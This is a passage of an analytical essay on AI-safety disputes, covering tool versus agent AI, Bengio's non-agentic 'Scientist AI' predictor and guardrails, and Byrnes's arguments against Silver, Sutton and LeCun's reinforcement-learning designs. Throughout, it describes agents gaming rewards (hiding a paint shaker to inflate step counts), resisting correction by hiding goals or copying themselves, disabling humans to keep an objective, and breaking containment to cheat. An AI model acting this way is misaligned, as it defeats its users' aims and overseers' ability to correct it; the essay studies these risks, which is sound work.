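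When people dispute what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the contested word with two new ones. Let a tool₁ be a system that displays its output instead of acting on it, and let a tool₂ be a system whose outputs are not selected for their effects on readers. Google Maps, as Karnofsky described it, is both. The bank forecaster is only a tool₁. Karnofsky's evidence from existing software shows that programmers could probably build AGI as a tool₁, but his assurance that there is "no reason to expect intentional trickery" holds only for a tool₂, so he needed a further premise that an AGI built as a tool₁ would also be a tool₂.

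So the dispute was partly verbal, but a real disagreement remains after the ban, about whether a system able to answer very hard questions would choose its answers for their effects. Yudkowsky thought this was difficult to avoid. Some commenters thought designers could avoid it by keeping the search for an answer separate from the choice of how to present it. Karnofsky's reason for thinking tools safe fails if Yudkowsky is right. If the commenters are right, Yudkowsky loses his argument about manipulation but keeps the one about plans that nobody can check.

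Anything with outputs can be described as pursuing a goal, so someone might say that even a tool₂ has one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) illustrates this with a rock, which could be described as having the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Karnofsky had already conceded that Google Maps can be described this way. We need some further principle to decide which descriptions count, such as whether they help explain what the thing does. Banning the word "goal" lets us ask whether a forecaster gains by frightening depositors without first settling what a goal is.

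### Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, who took part in the 2019 debate about the coffee robot, has since set out to build something close to a tool₂. His 2025 paper with colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divides agency into three "pillars": intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goal-directedness. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have as much intelligence as possible and little of the other two, so they place it outside K.

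Their idea of goal-directedness is quite demanding. On their account, an image classifier that learns only to match the data has no goal, but it has a preference if its designers artificially give one category twice the weight of another.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how they would train such a system. They blame current training methods for "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Language models learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and then developers reward the models for answers that people approve of.

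The new method starts by changing the data. Suppose somebody writes on a forum that a bank is about to fail. The training data would record only that this person made the claim on a certain date, because Bengio and colleagues reserve plain statements of fact for things like measurements, proofs and the results of computations. The predictor must then estimate how likely it is that the bank is about to fail, as one possible explanation of the post. A second component, the "explainer", proposes other explanations, perhaps that the writer has bet against the bank's shares. The predictor thus learns to explain what people say without having to learn to talk like them.

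The most important rule for the dispute about tools is what Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Training may score the predictor only on how well it accounts for a fixed set of data, never on what happens after somebody uses its predictions. The rule also forbids developers from choosing between two saved versions based on which did better in use. What happened to the bank can go into the data for a later training run, but only as one more observation.

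Under this rule the predictor gets no credit for the panic. It can still predict that publishing 2 per cent would keep depositors calm and that publishing 99 per cent would ruin the bank. Ordinary, readable code around the predictor then selects which forecast to release, using criteria that people have written and checked. The system still chooses the forecast by its consequences, but the choice no longer happens inside the trained network, where it would be hard to inspect.

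Could training produce a scheming predictor by accident? Bengio and colleagues prove a bound:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The predictors that could exist before training can be grouped by accuracy. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument is that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training never rewards harm or anything that follows from it.

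The inequality is nearly true by definition, so the argument depends on the two factors, which Bengio and colleagues defend by reasoning but have not measured. A critic who expects accurate predictors of human behaviour to develop goals will say that C could be enormous. If C were a billion in this example, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, though they think a dangerous plan would still show up as a pattern of errors that training would penalise. This seems to be the best point for a sceptic to challenge, because an experiment on it could change somebody's mind.

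### When predictions choose actions

A more familiar objection is that someone can build an agent out of a predictor that has no goals. A trader with access to a perfectly honest predictor could write a short program that goes through every action open to him, uses the predictor to estimate how much money each would probably make, and carries out the most profitable one. That may well be spreading a rumour that a bank is failing. The predictor still has no goals and its predictions are still honest, but the program and the predictor together are an agent by anybody's definition. The trader has changed "display" to "execute", as the commenters said in 2012 that someone could.

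Bengio and colleagues accept this. They say that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", and they leave the safety of such systems for other work. Whether Scientist AI is outside K therefore depends on what the name covers. The predictor alone may be outside K, but people use products, and a product built around the predictor may be inside K.

Their answer is to use the predictor as a guardrail as well. At Davos in January 2026, Bengio explained that an honest predictor could estimate the probability of harm from each action an untrusted agent proposes, and veto the action if that probability is too high (Digital Watch, *Next Phase of Intelligence*, 2026). The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, pointed out that somebody would have to set the threshold. Bengio agreed and said that society should do it, as it does for nuclear power stations.

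However, a guardrail that limits the risk of each action can still allow a high total risk. Suppose it allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of harm. If an agent takes a million actions just below that threshold, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does harm is about 63 per cent. Someone therefore has to limit the total risk as well. The trader also has to want a guardrail, so Gwern's premise about incentives applies here too.

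LawZero, the non-profit trying to build Scientist AI, has grown quickly. Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In July 2026, LawZero published the safety case described above. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, proposes experiments to test them, and says that current research includes extending the design to agents. In the same month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA. LawZero had about 25 researchers around that time and hoped to have about 70 by the end of the year.

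The largest sum came in September, when Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, as LawZero announced. In February, the two governments had already named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero will use the money for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada. LawZero has made a good deal of progress in funding and staffing but less in engineering, at least judging by the July paper, which lists requirements for the program that would rewrite the training data but doesn't supply the program.

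### Should AI have goals?

In February 2026 LeCun objected to the idea of AI without goals, and Bengio replied that he opposes only implicit and uncontrolled goals. LeCun had a practical interest in the question because he was already building a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop AI that copes better with the real world. The company raised $1.03 billion the following month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

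Chalmers's test works well on this exchange if we ban the word "goal" and use two terms instead. A goal₁ is an objective that designers write down and can inspect and change. A goal₂ is a tendency a network picks up in training, without anybody asking for it, to steer towards some outcome. If LeCun means that a useful machine needs a goal₁, Bengio can agree, because he puts that kind of objective in the code around his predictor. If Bengio means that a goal₂ is dangerous, LeCun can probably agree, since in 2019 he wanted objectives that engineers could see and update.

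Much of the dispute was therefore about wording, and LeCun's reading was understandable. LawZero describes its system under the heading "A scientist, not an agent", and a reader can easily miss the qualification in phrases such as "goals of its own".

At least two disagreements seem to remain, judging by what the two men have said elsewhere. One is about how easily a goal₂ arises. Bengio thinks ordinary training on human text and human approval already produces such goals. LeCun's 2019 view that existential threats have to be designed on purpose seems to leave little reason to worry about goals that nobody designed.

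The other disagreement is over where to put the safeguards. LeCun wanted them in the machine's own objective, and Bengio wants a separate predictor, with no stake in the result, to check each action. One advantage of Bengio's version is that the guardrail could in principle work from a plain description such as "people can no longer switch the machine off", so designers wouldn't have to foresee every way that could happen. But it helps only if the predictor is honest, so this disagreement depends on the size of C.

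Neither man's position refutes Russell's argument. The coffee robot's objective was a goal₁, and it still gave the robot a reason to disable the human. Making a goal explicit lets people look for such problems before they switch the machine on, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find them.

### How the 2012 forecast has fared

Karnofsky's forecast that AGI would by default be a tool looks wrong. Leading models now work as agents, which write and run programs, use other software and carry on for hours without checking with anyone. But he was right that producing an output and acting on it are separable steps. For several years most people used language models as tools, to produce text that a human then read and used or threw away. This separability made it easy for developers to turn the models into agents later, by arranging for software to carry out their outputs and training them to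 do longer tasks.

The incentives worked much as Gwern expected, though it is hard to say which half of his argument explains this. Customers wanted finished work instead of advice, as the economic half predicts. The half about intelligence is harder to judge because Gwern counts many things as actions, including a network's choice of which part of an image to examine closely. Making such choices may well make a network more capable, but it doesn't give the network a reason to mislead people. Described without the word "agent", this part of his evidence shows that choosing helps a system to learn, but not that capable systems must choose their answers for the effect on the reader.

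Developers' preference for agents is evidence about what people build, but not about whether the general claim is true, since developers would have the same preference if agents were harmless. It also doesn't count against Karnofsky's view that tools are safer, because people often choose the less safe of two products. His position has in a way become more alarming, because he thought an extremely powerful agent would probably be a disaster and was relying on a forecast about tools that has failed.

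Evidence about the general claim has to come from how agents behave. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes incidents from the preceding months in which agents broke out of their containment to cheat at assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. These incidents show that agents do such things in practice, and they fit the claim that agents misbehave unless something prevents it. But a list of incidents can't show that most agents do, because it leaves out the occasions when nothing happened. The incidents also involved agents that people caught, whereas the Singularity Institute's claim was about one that nobody could stop.

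The reason for the failures is also uncertain. An agent that cheats at a task may be pursuing a high score, which is close to what the Singularity Institute feared from a machine with a utility function. An agent that joins in a cyberattack nobody asked for may have picked up a goal₂ from its training, as Bengio would expect. The two explanations call for different remedies. To test Karnofsky's side of the argument, researchers could give a model the same tasks twice, once with permission to act and once only to propose a plan, and compare how often the plans contain something the model's developers would have forbidden. If the proposals were just as bad, the danger would lie in how the model chooses its plans, and having it display them would protect people only if somebody read them carefully.

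## Reinforcement-learning agents: Byrnes against Silver and Sutton

David Silver, Richard Sutton and Steven Byrnes all expect the most powerful AI to be reinforcement learning (RL) agents that learn mainly from acting in the world, and much less from human text. Silver worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Sutton is one of the founders of RL. Byrnes, a physicist by training, works full-time on how to make agents of this type safe. Other people doubt that future AI will be of this kind. Since these three share that expectation, they argue about whether anyone knows how to steer such an agent, whereas Karnofsky and his critics disagreed about what kind of machine people would build.

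### A reward that the user adjusts

Silver and Sutton set out their plan in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), a preprint of a book chapter. Byrnes (2025) reproduces the relevant page and argues against it in "'The Era of Experience' has an unsolved technical alignment problem".

Silver and Sutton's plan starts from what they call grounded signals, which are measurable quantities in the world, such as profit, exam results, error rates or energy consumption. They think an agent that maximised even one of these very effectively might become broadly intelligent, because a simple goal in a complicated world can require many skills. But an agent that maximises only profit is little use to someone who wants to learn Spanish, so they let the user guide the reward. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and outputs the reward as a single number.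 That number might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken if the user asks to get fitter, or it might be an exam result if the user wants to learn Spanish.

The user also gives feedback, for instance on how satisfied they are, which adjusts the network to choose and combine the signals better. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback at the top and the measured signals below. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning without human involvement. They offer this as a sketch of one approach that may work. On a podcast, Silver applied the idea to the old example of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because somebody asked for paperclips. He suggested that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change its mix of signals before it got that far. He added that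 he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

### Byrnes's general claim

Byrnes expects this plan to produce something like a human sociopath, which cooperates only while it benefits from cooperating. His newest statement of the general claim is *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (Byrnes, July 2026). In that paper, kind K is any AGI that chooses its actions by RL or by searching through possible plans with a model of the world. He thinks today's language models are mostly outside K because they get most of their behaviour from imitating people. He lists Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence, Sutton's Oak Lab and LeCun's AMI Labs among those trying to build an AGI of this kind.

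Byrnes claims that such systems tend to be ruthless, but he says he does not mean "guaranteed-fatal". He compares building them to space travel, which is also terrifying but which people do anyway, after a lot of work on what could go wrong. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists. His claim is therefore that these agents will be indifferent to people unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

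Four premises support it:

1. The reward function will miss what its designers meant.
2. What the agent learns to want will differ from the reward.
3. Correcting the agent by trial and error will stop working once it can plan around the corrections.
4. An agent without built-in social drives will be indifferent to people.

On an argument map, the first two would be separate reasons to think the agent will have the wrong goals. The third explains why nobody would correct them in time, and the fourth explains why wrong goals would be dangerous rather than just odd.

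### Rewards that miss what was meant

An agent is scored by the reward function its programmers wrote, even if they intended something else. In one well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game scored highly by going round in circles instead of following the course. In another, a program playing noughts and crosses on an unlimited board won by requesting moves so far away that the opposing program crashed. Byrnes suggests that the fitness agent could similarly attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise for ever and stop them from switching the agent off.

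The games show that many reward functions have loopholes. Byrnes has to show more than that, because Silver and Sutton let the user's feedback change the reward. He pictures their scheme as a hundred measured signals whose weights the feedback sets, and calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every available mixture of signals leads to disaster when maximised, a clever way of choosing the mixture doesn't help. That inference is valid, but he supports its premise with examples, not a proof. The feedback also keeps changing the mixture, so the agent may not maximise any one mixture for long.

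Whether an agent earns more by cheating can depend on how long the cheating goes undetected. Suppose the fitness agent earns 1 point for every 1,000 steps the tracker records, and honest coaching gets the user to walk 8,000 steps a day. Over 100 days, the agent earns 800 points. A paint shaker running nonstop at 100 recorded steps a minute would earn it 144 points a day. If the user finds the shaker after five days and permanently stops rewarding steps, the agent ends up with 720 points, fewer than it would have earned by coaching. If the agent can hide the shaker for six days, it gets 864 points and does better by cheating.

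So the feedback does some good, as long as the agent expects the user to find out soon. But the agent coaches only because it can't hide the shaker for long enough. Byrnes calls this control rather than alignment, which would require the agent to sincerely want what the user wants. How well the two-level scheme works therefore depends largely on his third premise, about whether correction keeps working.

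Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that one could also treat the human feedback as the only true reward. Byrnes replies that the agent could then gain by forcing people to give good feedback, or by changing them so that they want to. The same problem applies to Silver's distress signals.

Byrnes argues that a powerful optimiser working against a learned judge finds inputs the judge scores highly for no good reason, so a defender can't rely on the neural network to learn what the user really means. Researchers have produced strange images this way by maximising the output of an image classifier. With language models, this failure has often been harmless. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a model that just prints "bean bean bean" when developers push it too hard towards a learned judge's approval. Byrnes thinks the failure is harmless only because current RL methods are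 poor at producing capable agents. He may be right, but this part of his argument depends on algorithms that he acknowledges nobody has invented yet.

### What the agent learns to want

The agents Byrnes has in mind have both a reward function and a value function, which is a learned estimate of how good a situation or plan will turn out to be. An agent has to use this estimate to choose between plans, because it receives the reward for a plan only after carrying it out.

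Byrnes's clearest example is how people treat addictive drugs. Many people who have never tried such a drug avoid it, even though it would be highly rewarding, because they don't want to become addicts. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but the same behaviour in an agent would alarm a programmer who was relying on the reward function to determine what the agent wants.

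The second premise covers less than it seems to. *Foom & Doom 2* points out that an agent which learns continuously gets a reward for whatever it does, and this corrects the estimate for next time. The estimate can stay wrong mainly about actions the agent can't undo or never tries, but these include some of the acts people worry about most. For example, a penalty for distressing the user has no effect on what the agent wants until it has been applied, so an agent able to rewrite its own code might delete the penalty before then.

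Byrnes grants that a mistake in the value function could cancel a mistake in the reward, but considers it unlikely. Silver and Sutton's sketch gives no reason to expect it.

### When correction stops working

Silver and Sutton have built impressive agents even though nobody has solved these problems in general. Byrnes attributes this to what he calls the usual debugging loop. Developers train an agent and watch it, and if it does something they don't like, they switch it off, change the reward or the training, and try again. He expects the loop to keep working, and to make companies a lot of money, until an agent is good enough at planning to treat its developers' corrections as an obstacle. Just as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its developers to change its goals can hide those goals or copy itself somewhere they can't reach.

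This premise is Byrnes's answer to a question nobody asked LeCun in 2019, about what a machine would do if it could tell that its objective was about to be updated. It is also the premise whose falsity matters most to Silver's paperclip story, because the story assumes that the system receives the signal of people's distress and has no reason to interfere with it.

The best challenge came from a reader in the comments, who suspected that developers would have to solve the problem of loopholes before they could build very capable agents. An agent rewarded for research that looks good would learn to write papers that look good but are wrong, and its abilities would stop growing until somebody fixed the reward. In that case, developers would solve much of the problem in the course of making agents more capable.

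Byrnes replied with a simple scheme in which the owner tells the agent to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only once the money is in the bank, after a waiting period and some checks. He compared this to giving someone a few doses of an addictive drug and then offering more in return for work. The scheme could produce a useful and profitable agent that cares about nobody, and it would work until the agent could seize the button. He argued that it would not produce trustworthy alignment research, because a convincing mistake would also earn the reward.

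The reader disagreed about the research, thinking that in many fields checking a solution is much easier than finding one, and called this "easily my biggest crux here". Byrnes didn't say whether conceding this point would change his own mind. Their discussion had started with whether RL agents will turn on people and ended with whether people can tell good safety research from bad. The second question is much better because researchers can test it now.

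### Indifference, and people as a counterexample

Byrnes illustrates the fourth premise with a man called Ahmed, who is queueing for ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and will join the queue only if she already wants some. Most people also feel a slight pull to do what Ahmed is doing, especially if they like him. Byrnes attributes this pull to innate drives, and argues that a machine built without them will learn only the facts.

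Language models are different because their first stage of training turns observation directly into behaviour. A model trained on text where people use a certain word in a certain context becomes more likely to use it there, and it picks up people's kindness the same way. Byrnes therefore takes the apparent niceness of today's models as some evidence that they really are nice. He thinks more RL may be eroding that niceness, which experiments on reward-seeking could test.

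Most people aren't callous, even though on Byrnes's account the human brain chooses actions by RL and search. This would refute the claim that all K systems are ruthless, but not the "unless" version, because Byrnes thinks the brain's reward function contains something that makes kindness rewarding in itself for more than 95 per cent of people. As evidence, he cites sociopaths, who feel hunger, pain and curiosity like anyone else but don't reliably become kind when treated kindly. Psychologists who tried to teach them empathy apparently taught some of them to fake it. The comparison is suggestive because the learning method stays the same while the drives differ, but his source for the failed lessons is a popular book, and sociopaths may differ from other people in more than their drives.

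The claim risks circularity, because if somebody built a kind RL agent, a defender could always say that its reward function was one of the exceptions. Byrnes avoids this by specifying which reward functions the claim covers. He calls standard reward functions "behaviourist", which roughly means that they depend on what the agent does and what happens, whereas the human reward function also depends on what the person is thinking. Rewards based on heart rate, steps or satisfaction ratings are all behaviourist. The claim is then that powerful agents trained on behaviourist rewards will be indifferent to people. A single such agent that sincerely cared about people would count against it, though somebody would still have to show that the agent wasn't pretending.

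Another reader drew a different lesson from the human case, arguing that because people don't want to take cocaine, their own reward learning can't fully explain what they want, and they must have inherited their concern for the real world from evolution and culture. Byrnes agreed that people don't want to take cocaine, but concluded that RL doesn't imply wanting it, since people do learn by RL. Neither view helps Silver and Sutton much, since the reader thought that plans relying only on an agent's own RL would tend to end with the agent stimulating its own reward.

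Another question was why people don't form a group and live on mutual admiration, if admiration is rewarding. Byrnes said he couldn't answer with full confidence because he doesn't yet fully understand human social instincts, but he is "quite sure" that they work very differently from anything in Silver and Sutton's chapter. The two claims are compatible, since one can doubt that a step counter is the source of compassion without knowing what is. Still, a simpler mechanism than he expects might be enough.

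### LeCun's design, and a reply that changes it

Two years earlier, Byrnes had made a similar case against LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", which proposes an agent partly modelled on the brain. The agent has an "intrinsic cost" module that sums up its discomfort in one number, and it plans its actions to keep that number low over the long run. A separate critic learns to predict future discomfort. LeCun suggests building pain, hunger (a low battery) and curiosity into the module, as well as social drives such as enjoying human company and disliking human pain.

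LeCun wants the cost module to be "immutable" and protected from outside modification. In 2019 he had said that he and Russell might disagree about objectives that nobody can modify. By "immutable" he presumably means that the agent's learning must not change its drives, while engineers could still install new ones. The agent would have the same reason to resist that change as the coffee robot.

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that hunger, pain and curiosity each give the agent a reason to seek control. If people might not recharge it, for example, it will want to be able to recharge itself without asking. He also doubts that the social drives would work. LeCun describes them in a few words, so Byrnes guesses at the details. He imagines hired workers labelling video for joy, praise and pain, and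 a network trained on those labels to score new scenes. An agent could then get a perfect score by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin while they thanked it. The network would have to judge scenes unlike any the workers had labelled, and the critic would have to judge plans unlike any the agent had tried. The agent would in effect be searching for mistakes in both.

One commenter objected that LeCun's module would receive the agent's own summary of the world, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce the first problem, but said people would then have to label the agent's internal concepts, which could be harder.

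One reply, Roman Leventov's *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" to LeCun's architecture, which is also called H-JEPA. The controller tracks how much the agent's social and self-serving drives normally influence its plans in each situation. Saving power can reasonably dominate when a robot moves its arm, but people's happiness should matter more when it plans a whole day. If a plan for the day is unusually self-serving, the controller makes the agent reconsider it. Leventov would also add parts to the critic that judge whether a plan shows good ethics, good science and so on. He concedes that the controller might fail, and that if the robot can tamper with itself, "all bets are off".

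Leventov does defend one aspect of the original design. He thinks an agent torn between its own interests and other people's might be safer than a perfectly obedient one, which could fall into the wrong hands. Otherwise he proposes a different agent rather than arguing that LeCun's would be safe as described. Byrnes says that approach A fails because it builds K systems, and Leventov answers that another approach, A′, would avoid the failure. They could both be right. Someone who replies this way concedes the general claim for the original design, and the remaining dispute is about whether A′ avoids building K systems and whether anybody will use it instead of A.

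Whether A′ is outside K depends on the definition of K. If K covers every agent that uses RL or search, Leventov's agent is still a K, and if it worked, it would be a counterexample to the strict general claim. If K is defined by the relevant feature, a reward or cost function that doesn't produce real concern for people, he is trying to take the design out of K. The same difficulty came up with the safeguard terms on Russell's coffee robot.

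Byrnes responded that he had no idea what code to write for the extra parts, even if only one person's opinion about good ethics and science counted. Leventov's answer, *Aligning an H-JEPA agent* (2023), moves the design further from K by training the agent on the outputs of an already aligned language-model system. This brings back the imitation that Byrnes thinks makes language models safer. The proposal also assumes that somebody has already built an aligned system capable enough to teach the new one.

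### Naming Yudkowsky's cruxes for him

Byrnes is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about solving these problems, and in *Foom & Doom 2* he lists three apparent cruxes between them:

- **Evolution.** Evolution designed human drives, and the drives then shaped what people want, so there were two steps between the designer and the result. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky expects the same for AI, whereas he expects programmers to write the drives directly.
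- **Preferences about the future.** Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to care, at least by default, only about how the world ends up. He thinks it could also care about what happens on the way.
- **The target.** Byrnes thinks a wider range of goals would turn out acceptably.

The second of these matters a good deal for whether people can stay in charge. An AI that wants a person to end up with power might lock her somewhere safe, take over the world and hand it to her later, but it can't do that if it wants her to have power continuously.

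A commenter called Jeremy objected that Yudkowsky never says what Byrnes attributes to him, and called the account "strawmanning". Byrnes pointed to an essay in which Yudkowsky argues that coherent decisions imply a utility function. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so Byrnes reasoned that the essay makes sense only if Yudkowsky is assuming preferences about future states. Jeremy replied that Yudkowsky states which goals he is assuming in the essay's examples, such as the hospital one. A second commenter agreed with Jeremy and said that Yudkowsky uses the word "consequentialism" differently. Byrnes remained unconvinced, but added a note to the post saying that he might be misreading Yudkowsky, and later said he had stopped making the claim.

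By then Byrnes thought that he and his critics mostly agreed about what AI would be like and were arguing only about what Yudkowsky believes, though the second commenter was surprised to hear that they agreed. The discussion couldn't settle what Yudkowsky believes, because the commenters, like Byrnes, were speaking for him. Yudkowsky could settle it by saying whether he would be more hopeful if he became convinced that a superintelligence can stably care about what happens on the way. The list is good evidence of what makes Byrnes more optimistic, but until Yudkowsky answers, it is only a hypothesis that the same points explain why he is less optimistic.

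Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had a similar complaint about the same post. Byrnes had reported that Greenblatt called the change from game-playing RL agents to language models "continuous", and had found this baffling because the two are so different for alignment. Greenblatt answered that a transition can be continuous even if its start and end differ in important ways. A reader suggested banning the word, and Greenblatt agreed.

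Byrnes considered three arguments for expecting purely future-directed AI, and has since described them as "directionally valid", though not airtight. This description is useful because it helps an opponent see how much of Byrnes's view depends on those arguments.

### What would change Silver's or Sutton's mind?

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X within about a day, and Byrnes answered him there. Neither Silver nor Sutton seems to have published a longer response that goes through the four premises. The diagnosis of their position therefore relies largely on Byrnes's account, along with their chapter and what each has said elsewhere. Byrnes himself qualified his reading of the two-level scheme with "a big 'if'".

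For Silver, the crux is probably the general claim. He has said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so he would presumably worry about his own programme if he came to believe its agents would be indifferent to people. The general claim's third premise looks like the one to discuss with him, because his scheme depends on feedback that keeps working as agents improve.

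Sutton's position is harder to identify. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked whether the threat is a property of AIs, which "don't even exist yet", or something people are projecting onto them. Byrnes points out that Sutton's own chapter reasons confidently about agents that don't exist yet. In September 2025 Sutton told a conference that fear of AI is exaggerated and that the people stoking it benefit from it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). That claim could mean that he rejects any or all of the premises.

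Sutton may also reject the argument's unstated assumption that people ought to decide what these agents want. He argued at a 2023 event that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day, as Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?*. To the worry that choosing an agent's reward function would take away its freedom, Byrnes answers that people are born with drives they didn't choose and can still be free, and that a programmer has to write some reward function anyway.

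It would help to ask Sutton whether he would want developers to use a reward function that reliably made agents care about people, if somebody found one. If he said yes, he and Byrnes could go back to arguing about whether the signals in the chapter are enough. If he said no, better evidence about reward functions would not bring them closer to agreement.

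## Whether future AI will be the dangerous kind: Byrnes and Gooen

Silver and Sutton, like Byrnes, expect the most powerful AI to be RL agents. Many people who find Byrnes too pessimistic don't expect this. They point out that neither humans nor language models usually pursue goals ruthlessly, and ask why later AI should be different. Byrnes replied in December 2025 in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. He agrees about humans and language models, but argues that later AI may lack whatever restrains them.

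### Why people and language models aren't ruthless

Byrnes thinks the human brain's reward function includes what he calls Approval Reward. It makes people feel good when someone they are dealing with seems pleased, and bad when that person seems unhappy. It also responds to imagined company, so people take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. On this account, someone who saves for three months to buy a car enjoys feeling sensible from the first week, so saving isn't only a sacrifice for a later benefit.

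Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain why human intuitions mislead people about AI. An agent with a goal has a reason to keep that goal, as the coffee robot did. But people also care whether their friends and heroes would admire their desires, and friends often admire someone who can change their mind. People therefore find it normal to change their values over the years and to back off when somebody dislikes the way they are helping. They also expect institutions to work, which Byrnes attributes to the roughly 99 per cent of people who take pride in following and enforcing norms. An agent without Approval Reward would change its values, back off or uphold norms only when it benefited from doing so.

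Byrnes thinks that language models have picked up something like Approval Reward by imitating people, but that RL agents will have it only if programmers write it into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do. His account of the brain is a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because it can explain almost any long-term plan. But the argument about AI needs only the weaker claim that something in human motivation restrains people and that training on human text passes some of it on to language models.

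Byrnes says his main point is not that AI will definitely lack Approval Reward, but that many disagreements about alignment depend on whether it will. His argument then has this form:

- General claim: AI that gets its abilities by searching for ways to bring about outcomes will be ruthless, unless something like Approval Reward restrains it.
- Classification: the AI that overtakes people will get its abilities this way and will have no such restraint.

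### What Gooen accepted and what he rejected

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, commented under the post that it seemed "very feasible" to create sophisticated AI that doesn't act like a "scary maximizer". He thought developers were already doing this and would probably continue. He also found the history of engineering a better guide than comparisons with human brains.

Byrnes replied that they probably disagreed mostly because Gooen was "expecting LLMs forever". His example was AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. He said that it acts as a scary maximiser, and that nobody knows how to make a superhuman Go player except by techniques that produce scary maximisers. He listed three sources of an AI's abilities: imitating people, following rules that people write by hand, and searching for whatever achieves a goal. He thought only search could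 take a system far beyond what people already know.

Gooen then corrected Byrnes, saying that he wouldn't say he expected LLMs to last forever. He agreed that systems like AlphaZero are "very scary", and said he had worried more about alignment a few years earlier, when they looked like the future of the field. But he thought that whatever replaced LLMs would more likely than not be about as scary or less, because frightening systems are hard to sell. Systems like AlphaZero are nearly black boxes and very hard to steer, and he expected businesses to avoid both properties. He allowed that some advance might make scary systems so capable that companies would accept these drawbacks, but he considered it unlikely.

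This comes close to answering both conditional questions. If Gooen learned that the AI that overtakes people would work like AlphaZero, he would worry. Telling him again that such systems are dangerous would change little, because he already thinks so and doesn't expect businesses to rely on them. He therefore rejects the classification. He may not accept all of the general claim either, because a system that nobody can steer can be scary even if it isn't ruthless in Byrnes's sense.

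In the December post, Byrnes declined to say whether more powerful language models would stay nice, because he didn't think they could become AGI at all. He was more definite two months later in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, February 2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence). He argued that either language models will keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, and some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence, or somebody will modify them to pursue outcomes in earnest, and they will become ruthless too.

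"LLMs forever" was therefore a poor name for the crux, which concerns where a system gets its abilities. Gooen doesn't expect LLMs to last forever and still isn't very alarmed, while Byrnes would be alarmed by an LLM that reached superintelligence.

Gooen and Byrnes also pictured different AI systems. Gooen had in mind an agent assembled from many calls to language models, each with a narrow job, little information and little access. Byrnes expects a single design that can figure anything out for itself, much as humans, whose brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years, figured out how to run companies and go to the moon. He used to work for an engineering firm that made guidance systems for nuclear weapons, where the engineers understood the device and its surroundings extremely well and knew what it should do in every situation. He couldn't see how to apply such methods to a company run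 by millions of AGIs, when he would have little idea what any of them was doing or ought to be doing. Gooen thought it was possible with a lot of work, by sorting tasks into categories, testing systems in realistic simulations and accepting some loss of competence to keep systems narrow.

### Forecasting what people will build

LeCun could point to existing systems to dispute Russell's claim that present-day AI systems optimise fixed objectives. Byrnes and Gooen are forecasting what kind of AI will overtake people. Nobody can inspect that AI yet, so each of them has to argue from trends and comparisons.

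A forecast also needs a date, and neither Byrnes nor Gooen gives one. Byrnes expects far more capable AI "maybe soon, maybe not, who knows", so its absence by any given year wouldn't prove him wrong. Suppose both thought there was a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody would first build the dangerous kind of AI. The chance would be 40 per cent over ten years and 92 per cent over fifty. If Gooen was thinking of the next decade and Byrnes of the next half-century, one could call it unlikely and the other nearly certain without disagreeing.

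Some writers are more careful about time frames. Carlsmith's six premises concern what will happen by 2070, and Thorstad keeps the date when he restates them in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. A premise-by-premise reply to Yudkowsky on the economics site Econlib (2016) criticizes him for not giving "an unconditional probability with a time frame".

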